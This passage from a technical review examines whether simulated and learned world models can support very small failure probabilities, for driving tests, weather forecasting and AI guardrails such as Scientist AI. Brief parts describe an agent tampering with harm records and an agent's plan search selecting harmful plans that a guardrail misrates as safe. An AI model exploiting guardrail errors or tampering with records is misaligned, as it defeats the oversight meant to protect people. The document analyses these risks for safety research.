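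### What happens in a different simulator

Running the same test in two simulators shows how strongly failures depend on modelling choices. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

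They also searched each simulator for failures, then checked the results in the detailed one. In one scenario, a slower car cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test. Six searches in the fast simulator, with about 600 tests each, found no failures that recurred in the detailed simulator. Six searches in the detailed simulator, with about 320 tests each, found an average of about 129 failures. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the averages were 17 for the fast simulator and 76 for the detailed one.

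Sorokin and colleagues' method trains a classifier to predict when the fast and detailed simulators will agree, and uses the fast one in those cases. It found more confirmed failures than either simulator alone. But when they reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the fast simulator on the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in a lane-change scenario.

These results matter for estimating failure probabilities, even though searches aimed at failures do not give those probabilities. A proposal or score function developed on the fast simulator could concentrate on runs that are harmless in the detailed simulator and miss the runs that fail in it.

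Even detailed simulators can disagree about whether a scenario leads to failure. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took dangerous pedestrian scenarios from PreScan and reran them in Pro-SiVIC, another industry-grade simulator. In 45 of them, the pedestrian detector failed in PreScan but worked in Pro-SiVIC. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough for the scenario to count as critical. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example of a lane-keeping system that fails in two simulators but passes in a third on the same road.

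A common precaution is to check each failure in the most detailed simulator available. The method in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) discards failures found in simpler simulators if they cannot occur in the most detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead start a new search in the detailed simulator from each failure found in a simpler one.

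In one test, the simple simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. A search that started from a failure found in that simulator needed 2,840 steps of the detailed simulator, compared with 46,800 for a search from scratch, although finding the first failure had taken 57,200 steps of the simple simulator. Both methods remove false alarms. They help much less with failures that have no counterpart in the simple simulator, because every search begins there.

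Even the most detailed simulator differs from the real world. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers can measure this gap against reference data, then bound and report it, for conventional simulators but not for those that generate video from a learned model. But most reference data describe ordinary operation, so a simulator can match them closely and still give a large error in the failure probability, as the t distribution shows.

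### Reporting the two errors separately

An analyst can report the sampling error and the sources of model-form error side by side without merging them into one interval. For the gust problem with 50 recorded gusts, the report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Simulated failure probability | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, for normal gusts with spread 1 and failure above 5 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval from $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$, from 570 draws |
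| Uncertain spread | 95% range from $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Heavier tail | $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom |
| Sudden sensor fault (not simulated) | Adds at most $3 \times 10^{-6}$, if a million recorded encounters contain no such fault |
| Icing (not simulated) | No estimate |

The interval for the sampling error assumes that the run has not missed a failure mode. The entry for the spread also assumes that gusts are normal. The entry for the heavier tail is one example, not an upper limit. A single combined interval would hide these differences and have to leave out icing, for which there is no number.

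The table also shows that more records of strong gusts would be more useful than extra draws, because they could confirm or rule out the heavier tail. Ten times as many draws would only narrow the range that is already the narrowest in the table.

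## Can a learned world model be validated by its own simulations?

An engineer who writes a gust simulator knows that it leaves out icing. Nobody has a full list of what a world model leaves out, because the model is learned from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system with adjustable parameters that approximates the probabilities of an environment's next state, given its current state and an action. To use it as a simulator, the analyst draws a next state from these probabilities, feeds it back in and repeats. Each simulated sequence of states is called a rollout.

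If the world model gives an explicit probability for every step, importance sampling and splitting are as easy to apply to it as to a language model. They can make the sampling error very small but do not reduce the model-form error.

### A guardrail that needs very small probabilities

Some researchers want to use such models to decide what other AI systems may do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. One part generates theories that explain the observed data. Another, a neural network called the inference machine, combines the theories into a probability for any question. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action an AI agent proposes. It would work out the plausible interpretations of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the action violates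 at least one of them, and block the action if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to be very low for an agent that acts often. If the agent takes a million actions a day, a threshold of $10^{-6}$ allows up to one harmful action a day on average. Reducing this to about one every three years requires a threshold of $10^{-9}$.

The newest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the action with abstaining from it. The guardrail blocks the action if its log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. For small probabilities, this limits the ratio between the two probabilities of harm. If abstaining carries a risk of $10^{-9}$ and the limit is a factor of ten, the guardrail has to distinguish $10^{-9}$ from $10^{-8}$.

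*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three components: a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI system meets the specification. The paper ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by the safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Level 2 requires learned causal models that people can test against published scientific ones, and Level 3 requires a full audit by human experts. Verifiers have a separate scale up to Level 10. A proof that harm has probability zero reaches Level 9, but it holds only relative to the world model, so a very strong verifier can be paired with a very weak model.

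### What a rollout depends on

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and proposes to raise the pressure in a tank. The tank bursts only if all three of its relief valves are stuck. The training data cover 10,000 days, during which each valve was stuck about ten times, but no two were stuck at once.

In world A, the valves stick independently, so all three are stuck with probability $(10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-9}$. World B is the same, except that on one day in 100,000 a hard frost freezes all three valves, which raises the probability to about $10^{-5}$. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 days include no such frost. The records then look the same in both worlds, and simulation cannot help to tell them apart:

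1. The computer produces each rollout from the model's parameters and a random seed.
2. Training produced those parameters from the training data, the design of the network and another random seed.
3. If both worlds give the same training data, training gives the same model in both.
4. The same model gives the same rollouts for the same seeds, whichever world is real.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If $D$ is the training data and $R$ is any set of rollouts, then

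$$\frac{P(A \mid D, R)}{P(B \mid D, R)} = \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D, A)}{P(R \mid D, B)}$$

The last fraction equals 1 because, once the data are fixed, the rollouts don't depend on the world. If the model treats the valves as independent, importance sampling can confirm the model's failure probability of $10^{-9}$ to within 1%, but even a trillion rollouts provide no evidence about frost.

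*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. Two theories can disagree about whether the data show when harm has occurred or when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories fit every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value. The difference matters once an agent can tamper with the records.

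In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues base their case for learning from simulated data partly on the game of Go. They point out that the rules fit on a page of code, yet AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from them. They expect Scientist AI to benefit in the same way, because its world model could generate unlimited training examples for the inference machine, whose accuracy would then depend only on computing power. This works for Go because the programmers know the rules exactly. If AlphaGo had instead learned the rules from recorded games and missed one that matters only in positions nobody had reached, playing against itself would not have revealed the missing rule. The paper defines a correct answer as the probability "according to the world model", so more computing power brings the inference machine closer to that probability even if the world model is wrong.

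Guardrails also have to evaluate actions that are rare in the training data. Oefinger and colleagues explain that a driving model trained on human driving is reliable only for actions that people took in similar situations, while the software under test may take others. Realistic rollouts are poor evidence that a model handles such actions well. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, and the one that generated better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions.

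### Catching a model that contradicts itself

Simulation can still reveal that a model is incoherent. Suppose that a model, when asked directly, gives a probability of $10^{-9}$ that raising the pressure will burst the tank, but the tank bursts in the model's own rollouts with probability $10^{-5}$. At least one of these numbers is wrong. Such contradictions are plausible because a neural network's direct answer only approximates what the underlying theories imply.

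The check takes few runs. If the probability is $10^{-5}$, the tank will burst once on average in 100,000 ordinary rollouts, whereas if it is $10^{-9}$, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a burst. Importance sampling also works, because an unbiased estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. An estimate of $10^{-5}$ therefore puts the probability implied by the rollouts above $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence. This lower bound is 500 times the direct answer of $10^{-9}$.

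A mismatch in the other direction is weaker evidence, because the proposal distribution may have missed a failure mode. An example is a direct answer of $10^{-5}$ when importance sampling gives $10^{-9}$.

Agreement between the two numbers shows only that the model is coherent. The model that treats the valves as independent passes the check because it gives $10^{-9}$ for both numbers, but in world B both are 10,000 times too low. Training may also make agreement more likely without making the answers more accurate. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a training process that removes inconsistencies between the system's probabilities, and a system can become fully consistent without any data on frost.

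Rollouts are more informative when someone compares them with outside knowledge. A search for the most likely burst would return a day on which three valves stick independently. An engineer might remember that all three are on the same unheated pipe. The model also implies that at least two valves are stuck on about 3 days in a million, whereas world B implies about 13. Maintenance logs from similar plants could show which figure is closer. Simulation helps by turning a claim about burst tanks, which are too rare to observe often enough, into a claim about stuck valves. But the evidence against the model comes from the engineer or the logs. Review is easier if the theories are in plain language, as Scientist AI's would be, than if the model is a black box.

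### Failures that exist only in the model

Rare-event methods search for any failure the model can produce, including those that occur only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model correctly reproduces real failures, which have probability $10^{-6}$, but also produces impossible ones with probability $10^{-5}$. This can happen even if the model makes an impossible jump just once in 100 million steps. If every such jump ends in failure, about one in 100,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps contains a spurious failure.

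Training hardly penalises such a flaw. It raises the average loss, measured in nats, by only about $10^{-5}$ per recorded sequence, and ordinary rollouts look fine 99,999 times out of 100,000. The perfect proposal for importance sampling, however, draws failures in proportion to their probability under the model. The share of spurious ones is therefore

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-5} + 10^{-6}} \approx 91\%$$

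An engineer who replays 100 of these failures will see about 91 that break the laws of physics, and can then repair the model. If nobody replays them, the estimated failure probability is 11 times too high, the guardrail blocks harmless actions, and developers may redesign the agent to avoid dangers that don't exist. An adaptive search may also fit its proposal to the spurious failures and miss the real ones, just as it can fit its proposal to a judge's false alarms.

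Reviewing the failures can also correct the estimate. If experts judge 9 of 100 failures from the perfect proposal to be real, the estimated probability of a real failure is 9% of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or about $10^{-6}$, with a relative error of about a third. Telling real failures from spurious ones isn't always so easy. Oefinger and colleagues want a formal procedure for attributing each failure to the simulator or to the software under test, but this requires data on real failures, which are scarce.

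However, reviewing simulated failures can only lower the estimate. Suppose another real mechanism has probability $10^{-5}$, but the model assigns it $10^{-15}$. It would account for about one in ten billion of the failures that the perfect proposal draws, so an expert who reviewed a million of them would almost certainly never see it. The corrected estimate would still be $10^{-6}$, but the real failure probability would be $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

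An agent that searches for good plans can end up selecting for this kind of error. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn of "false treasures", plans that work only in the model. For a guardrail, a false treasure is a harmful plan that it rates as safe. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is like this. A plan picked at random would rarely cause trouble, but an agent that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten. If these also have the highest predicted reward, because they cut corners, the agent will pick one almost every time. The guardrail's average error rate is then a poor guide to the safety of the actions it approves.

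### Training several models

A common safeguard is to train an ensemble, a group of models with different random starting points, and to distrust any prediction they disagree on. This assumes that the models make different errors where data are lacking. In the valve example, all the models learn from the same 10,000 days. If those days include no frost and every model treats the valves as independent, they all give $10^{-9}$, and their agreement reflects a shared gap in the data.

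Ensembles are more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the guardrail can then refuse to judge, but Oefinger and colleagues call ensemble disagreement a heuristic. They also mention conformal prediction, which uses recorded cases to set a limit that new cases exceed at no more than a chosen rate. This guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, and an agent that chooses unusual actions can easily violate that condition. An informative limit with an error rate of one in a million also needs about a million recorded cases.

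### Averaging over theories

A Bayesian guardrail considers many theories at once. If $\tau$ is a theory and $x$ is the proposed action, it calculates

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues for this using two theories that explain the data equally well, only one of which predicts harm. A model trained in the ordinary way may learn either one, while the average includes both. In the valve example, if the independence and frost theories start with equal weight, the frost theory still has a weight of 0.475 after 10,000 days without a frost, so the average is $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$. That is about half the true value in world B, and thousands of times better than the estimate from a model that learned only the independence theory.

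The result depends heavily on the starting weights, though. Scientist AI would favour short theories by halving a theory's starting weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If describing the frost takes ten extra bits, the frost theory starts with about a thousandth of the other theory's weight, and the average falls to $10^{-8}$. With 20 extra bits, it falls to $10^{-9}$, as if frost did not exist. Data from days without a frost cannot correct this, but a single recorded day with all three valves stuck would multiply the odds of the frost theory by 10,000.

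The system also has to find the theory. The 2025 paper compares this to a person with very poor eyesight trying to find every mountain in the world using only an altimeter, who may miss some unless they visit every spot. Similarly, a search over theories can miss a good one, just as subset simulation can miss a failure mode. The paper suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories, which would cover the hazards scientists already know about.

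The 2026 paper requires at least one of the models considered to be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. But a theory that the system could express may still have negligible weight, or the search may never reach it. They acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether a finite data set is enough to recognise the relevant hazards. The theorems address the danger that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many questions, but do not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data.

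If the correct theory is missing, a nearly correct one may not be enough. The 2024 paper notes that with independent observations, the weight then moves to the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Suppose world B is real and the system considers only two theories. One leaves out the frost and is otherwise exact. The other includes it but overstates the ordinary rate of stuck valves by 30%. The theory without frost has a divergence of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ nats per day, and the other has $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to the theory without frost, even though its probability for a burst is 10,000 times too low and the other theory's probability is almost exactly right. A safe guardrail needs a theory that is nearly correct about failures, but with ordinary data the weight depends mostly on how accurately a theory predicts ordinary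 days.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues replaces the average with an upper bound. They consider a set of theories that are all compatible with the data, and assume that one is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm under any of these theories is therefore at least as high as the true probability.

To keep absurd theories from determining the harm estimate, the method ranks theories by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest probability of harm under the remaining theories is never below the true one, however much data arrives. The proof does not require independent observations.

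The table compares this bound with the average in the valve example, for $\alpha = 4 \times 10^{-8}$. If world B is real, the correct value is about $10^{-5}$.

| Frost theory | Weight after 10,000 days | Average over theories | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the independent theory | 0.475 | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| 10 bits longer | $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
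| 20 bits longer | $8.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Not considered | – | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

The bound works much better than the average when the frost theory is available but has little weight. It fails in the last row because the proof assumes that the true theory has some starting weight. An analyst also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true or how much weight it started with.

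A very low $\alpha$ makes the guardrail very cautious. Suppose that, under one theory, the tank always bursts when an AI agent raises the pressure. If no agent has ever done so, the data do not contradict the theory, and it stays on the committee if it takes no more than 20 extra bits to state. The bound is then 100%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The theory can be removed only if someone raises the pressure in similar conditions and the tank holds.

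Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a pull pays out too much. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls. The 1,024 possible payout rules were equally likely at the start and always included the true one. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as averaging, so the test gives no clear reason to prefer the bound. The test also doesn't cover cases where the true theory is missing, and it used far higher risks than a real guardrail could accept. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions, since 25 pulls at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

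Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the guarantee should account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the probability of harm is at most about $10^{-3}$. Lowering that limit to $10^{-9}$ for the same number of steps would require $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$.

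They also argue that if AI systems can become able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a plan that succeeds 99% of the time only requires a model that is right about what usually happens, which is much easier than knowing the probability of a one-in-a-billion accident. Their more persuasive argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The value of $\varepsilon$ is one of these assumptions, and estimating it requires comparing the model's predictions with real events.

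## What real-world evidence can support a simulated probability?

A world model's predictions are hard to check against real events because each situation happens only once. If a model gives a 30% chance that the car ahead will brake, and the car brakes, the model may still have been right. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, address this by pooling many situations. They tested eleven video world models on 200 recorded traffic situations. Each model received up to two seconds of video from a car's front camera and generated 16 versions of the next six seconds.

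### One real outcome among 16 simulated ones

The test compares measurable quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead after four seconds. The same program reads this distance from the 16 generated videos and from the real one, which gives 17 distances per situation. If the model is correct, all 17 are draws from the same distribution, so the real distance is equally likely to take any place when they are ranked from shortest to longest. It is the shortest with probability 1/17 and the longest with probability 1/17. The chance that it falls outside the simulated range is therefore

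$$\frac{2}{16+1} \approx 11.8\%$$

This holds whatever the true distribution is in each situation, so the analyst can pool the ranks without knowing any of the true probabilities. Weather forecasters have long tested their forecasts this way.

Across the eleven models, the real outcome fell outside the range of all 16 samples in 28% to 61% of cases. Orbis 2 had the lowest rate, and its samples were roughly centred on the real outcomes but too close together. Other models' samples were shifted to one side of the real outcomes. Epona, for example, tended to place the car ahead too far away. The largest errors were in the motion of the car carrying the camera, and five models got even its initial speed wrong. Larger models were not reliably better. Orbis 2 has one billion parameters and did better than models with 16 and 22 billion.

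These errors concern ordinary driving. With 16 samples, the test can only measure how often real outcomes fall in the outer 6% on either side, and it counts a slightly short gap the same as a crash. A model that is otherwise perfect but never generates a one-in-a-million crash would still score 11.8%. Generating a million futures per situation would make the test finer, but estimating to within 10% how often real outcomes exceed a one-in-a-million limit would also require about 100 million recorded situations.

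Errors in ordinary outcomes can imply large errors in the tail. Liu and colleagues calculate that, if outcomes are normally distributed, Orbis 2's results correspond to a spread about 0.64 times the real one. An outcome three real standard deviations from the mean is then 4.7 of the model's standard deviations away. Its real probability is about 1 in 700, but the model's probability for it would be about 1,000 times smaller.

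A forecast that doesn't depend on the scene can also pass the pooled test. Suppose the car ahead brakes in half of all situations, leaving a gap of around 10 metres, and otherwise stays around 40 metres ahead. A forecast that always draws from this mixture puts about half its samples near each distance. The real gap ranks in the lower half of the samples when the car brakes and in the upper half when it doesn't, so the pooled ranks look uniform. Liu and colleagues prove this in general, so they also measure how much each model improves on such a forecast. Nine of the eleven models did better, and Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than the forecast's.

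### Does the simulated world respond correctly?

A forecast that does not depend on the scene could give the right crash rate for the recorded traffic, but it would be useless for testing a new vehicle, because the simulated world must respond to what that vehicle does. *DriveOddsBench* does not test whether forecasts respond to the vehicle's actions, since no model received the camera car's future actions.

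Recordings contain little information about unusual actions. Suppose 10,000 recordings show a car ahead stopping suddenly, and the driver behind swerves in ten of them and brakes in the rest. If the vehicle under test always swerves, its simulated outcomes depend on what the model learned from those ten cases and from swerves in other situations. The model's average accuracy over all 10,000 mostly measures how well it predicts braking.

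Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence that a learned simulator should meet before anyone relies on its results. Each level also requires the evidence from the levels below it.

| Level | Evidence required | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | No safety claim |
| L1 | Different commands lead to correspondingly different outcomes | The model responds, though perhaps incorrectly |
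| L2 | Stated limits on conditions and simulated time, checks against real behaviour within them, and a detector that refuses other inputs | Verdicts within the limits |
| L3 | A procedure that attributes failures to the simulator or to the vehicle | Failures beyond the limits can be explained, but verdicts there still don't count |
| L4 | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Verdicts within the limits count as safety evidence |

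The levels adapt existing credibility practices for conventional simulators. Verification, validation and accreditation assesses whether a simulator is accurate enough for a declared use, rather than whether it is realistic. The road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality treats conditions outside a system's declared limits as a source of risk. According to Oefinger and colleagues, these procedures require independent facts to check the simulator against, and nobody has adapted them to learned video simulators. They add that the most recent treatment by a standards body mentions world models but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

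The declared use matters just as much for a conventional simulator. Accurate braking distances on dry roads may be enough to choose between two brake designs, but not to estimate a crash probability of $10^{-6}$ if most crashes happen on ice.

The driving models Vista and Epona ranked differently on visual quality and response to commands. Vista scored better on the standard measure of video realism, 151 against 159 (lower is better). But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of 400 clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% expected from guessing. Epona's simulated path also stayed within half a lane width of the commanded one for an average of 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's. None of these measurements shows that the surrounding traffic reacted realistically.

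*DriveOddsBench* also evaluates Epona and Vista. The real outcome fell outside Epona's samples in 49.5% of cases and outside Vista's in 51.2%, so one model can follow commands much better than another and still be about as overconfident.

Even L4 does not establish that a small probability is correct. If a simulator makes every vehicle's failure probability 100 times too low, its estimates still correlate perfectly with the real probabilities. Developers could use it to identify the safer of two versions, but not to determine whether either is safe enough. For failures with probability $10^{-6}$, measuring the correlation would also be impractical, because almost no version would fail in a real trial.

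### Evidence from weather and climate

Forecasters check weather models against observations every day, and some of these models are based on physical laws. In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017) applied a form of splitting to PlaSim, a simplified physical model of the climate, to study unusually high 90-day average temperatures in western Europe. At regular intervals, the method copied the runs that were heading towards extreme heat and stopped some of the others.

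A 1,000-year ordinary simulation contained one 90-day period more than 2°C warmer than normal. A run of the sampling algorithm contained several hundred and used a fraction of the computation. Ragone and colleagues used about 1,100 simulated years in total to estimate how hot a heat wave must be to occur only once every 1 to 10 million years. Their results agreed with the ordinary simulation for heat waves that occur once every 10 to 300 years. The agreement supports the sampling method, but it does not show that the real climate behaves the same way, because both sets of results come from the climate model PlaSim.

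Learned models can guide the sampling without supplying the probabilities. For a one-week heat wave, today's temperature is a poor predictor of which runs will become extreme. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an emulator, a fast learned imitation of the climate model PlaSim, on 100 years of PlaSim output. The splitting method copies the runs that the emulator forecasts are likely to become extreme, while PlaSim still simulates every step of every run.

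With 400 runs, the median estimates were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the reference simulation. Splitting with current temperature as the score found no heat waves hotter than about the once-in-100-years level. The emulator alone gave wrong frequencies even for roughly once-in-10-years events. But its forecasts were good enough to rank the runs, and errors in a score function do not bias the estimate, although they can make it less precise. Lancelin and colleagues do not settle how faithfully PlaSim's extremes represent the real world.

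*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports well-constrained uncertainty for very small probabilities estimated directly from emulators, but warns that an emulator may not generalise to conditions missing from its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model can extrapolate to storms stronger than those in its training data. They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above. They then gave both versions the early stages of 20 Category 5 storms from later years. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970 hectopascals. The full version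 predicted the strengthening fairly well, but the restricted version's predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the restricted version started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weak storms, and the restricted version's forecasts gave no sign of the problem. Developers of other world models could run the same experiment by leaving the worst known accidents out of training and checking whether the model can still produce them. A model that cannot would be a poor source of probabilities for accidents worse than any on record. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because the test covers only the kinds of accident left out of training.

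Similar events in other regions can fill a regional gap in a model's training data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun et al., 2026) examines the Dubai storm of April 2024, whose rainfall was nearly twice the local maximum in the training data. Two of three learned models predicted the storm closely five days ahead. The training data included similar storms with as much rain in other regions, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

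Newer models handle strong storms better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares learned models with Europe's leading physical forecasting system on 178 cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, a learned model called FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of cases. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and a rank test like the one for driving models showed errors in its stated uncertainty. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database predicts storm strength better than a specialised regional model. Learned models therefore need not underestimate strong storms.

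Yet predicting how an existing storm will develop over the next few days is easier to check than predicting how often such storms form. Lancelin's emulator made forecasts good enough to guide the search for heat waves, but it got their frequency wrong.

### Checking near misses level by level

Near misses are common enough to count, so they can test part of a simulated probability. Suppose splitting gives an aircraft a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per encounter, using six levels with a factor of 0.1 each. The operator has records of 30,000 real encounters with no failures. About 3,000 of them reached the first level, 300 the second and 30 the third, as the simulator predicted. The records therefore confirm the first three factors, with a relative error of about 18% in their product, while the last three still depend on the simulator:

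$$p = \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}_{\text{confirmed by records}} \times \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}_{\text{simulator only}} = 10^{-6}$$

The table shows the real failure probability if each of the last three factors differs from 0.1.

| Real value of each of the last three factors | Real failure probability | Multiple of the simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.125 |
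| 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| 0.2 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8 |
| 0.3 | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27 |
| 0.46 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 |

The last row is the highest value consistent with the records, since 30,000 encounters without a failure give an upper bound of $10^{-4}$ by the rule of three. Matching near misses lower this bound only if the engineer can also justify a limit on each of the remaining factors, such as 0.2.

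The check can still expose large errors early. If the aircraft fails in gusts above 4.75 standard deviations, the third level is at 3.09. Under a normal distribution, about 30 of 30,000 recorded gusts would exceed that level, compared with about 156 under the heavier-tailed t distribution from the earlier gust problem. Failures would be about 800 times as likely under the t distribution as under the normal, so counting the gusts above the third level could prevent an error of that size.

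However, a simulator can match the observed number of near misses even if it omits the cause of most failures. In the altimeter example, turbulence caused almost all the near misses, but altimeter drift caused almost all the failures. A simulator without altimeter drift would still predict the frequency of near misses almost perfectly, so the engineer should compare the causes of near misses as well as their number.

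Each further level also needs ten times as many real encounters. Observing about 30 cases takes 300,000 encounters at the fourth level and 30 million at the sixth. A simulator avoids this growth by restarting from saved states, and engineers can sometimes do something similar on a test track by starting trials in the situation that marks a given level. With 900 trials started at the third level, they could measure the fourth factor to within 10%. But the starting situations must occur in the same proportions as in real near misses. If every trial starts with a working altimeter, the measured factor applies only to aircraft with working altimeters.

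An analyst could use extreme value theory to extrapolate from recorded near misses instead of relying on a simulator for the last three factors. Lancelin and colleagues tried this kind of extrapolation with samples of 400 simulated summers. The range of the fits included the correct answer, but for heat waves that occur about once in 10,000 years, it was up to four times as wide as the range from splitting. The fits also depended strongly on which summers the sample included.

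For video world models, even the first levels are hard to check. For nearly all the models in *DriveOddsBench*, hard braking was too rare to test, and the measuring program could not reliably read the lowest time to collision from the models' videos.

### Testing components separately

If a failure requires several components to fail together, engineers can test each one separately with far fewer trials than they would need to test the whole system. Suppose an aircraft is in danger only when its main sensor and its backup alarm both fail, each with probability $10^{-3}$. Measuring each probability to within 10% takes about 100,000 trials, compared with 100 million for a combined probability of $10^{-6}$.

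The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If one main-sensor failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the alarm, such as a power cut, the combined probability is about $10^{-5}$. To show with 95% confidence that the alarm fails in at most one in 1,000 sensor failures, the engineer needs to observe 3,000 sensor failures, with the alarm working every time. At one sensor failure per 1,000 trials, that takes three million trials, as many as the rule of three requires for the complete system.

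Unplugging the sensor 3,000 times would be much quicker, but it would not reproduce power cuts. Component tests reduce the number of trials needed only to the extent that engineers can identify and test shared causes of failure.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A few real trials can correct a simulator efficiently when failures are common. The engineer runs each of $n$ real trials in the simulator as well, under the same conditions, and adds the average difference to the estimate from a much larger number of simulated runs:

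$$\hat p = \hat p_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I_{\text{real},i} - I_{\text{sim},i}\right)$$

Here $I_{\text{real},i}$ equals 1 if trial $i$ fails in reality, and $I_{\text{sim},i}$ equals 1 if it fails in the simulator. If the trials follow the real distribution of conditions, the correction removes the simulator's bias on average. Suppose 5% of real trials fail and the two outcomes disagree in 1% of trials. The variance is then about $0.01/n$, compared with $0.0475/n$ for counting real failures alone, so the engineer needs about a fifth as many real trials for the same precision.

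With a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, 10,000 paired trials will almost certainly contain no failures, real or simulated. The correction is then zero, so the estimate equals the simulator's. The real trials still give an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ on the failure probability, but adding simulated runs does not lower it.

Bayesian methods express the remaining doubt about a simulated probability as a number and update it with the results of real trials. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 95% chance that the simulated value of $10^{-6}$ is right and a 5% chance that the real failure probability is $10^{-3}$. After 3,000 real trials without a failure, the chance of the higher value drops from 5% to 0.3%. If the alternative is $10^{-5}$ instead, even 30,000 trials without a failure lower its chance only from 5% to 3.9%. A few thousand trials can therefore give strong evidence against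 a simulator that underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 1,000, but distinguishing $10^{-6}$ from $10^{-5}$ takes hundreds of thousands of trials.
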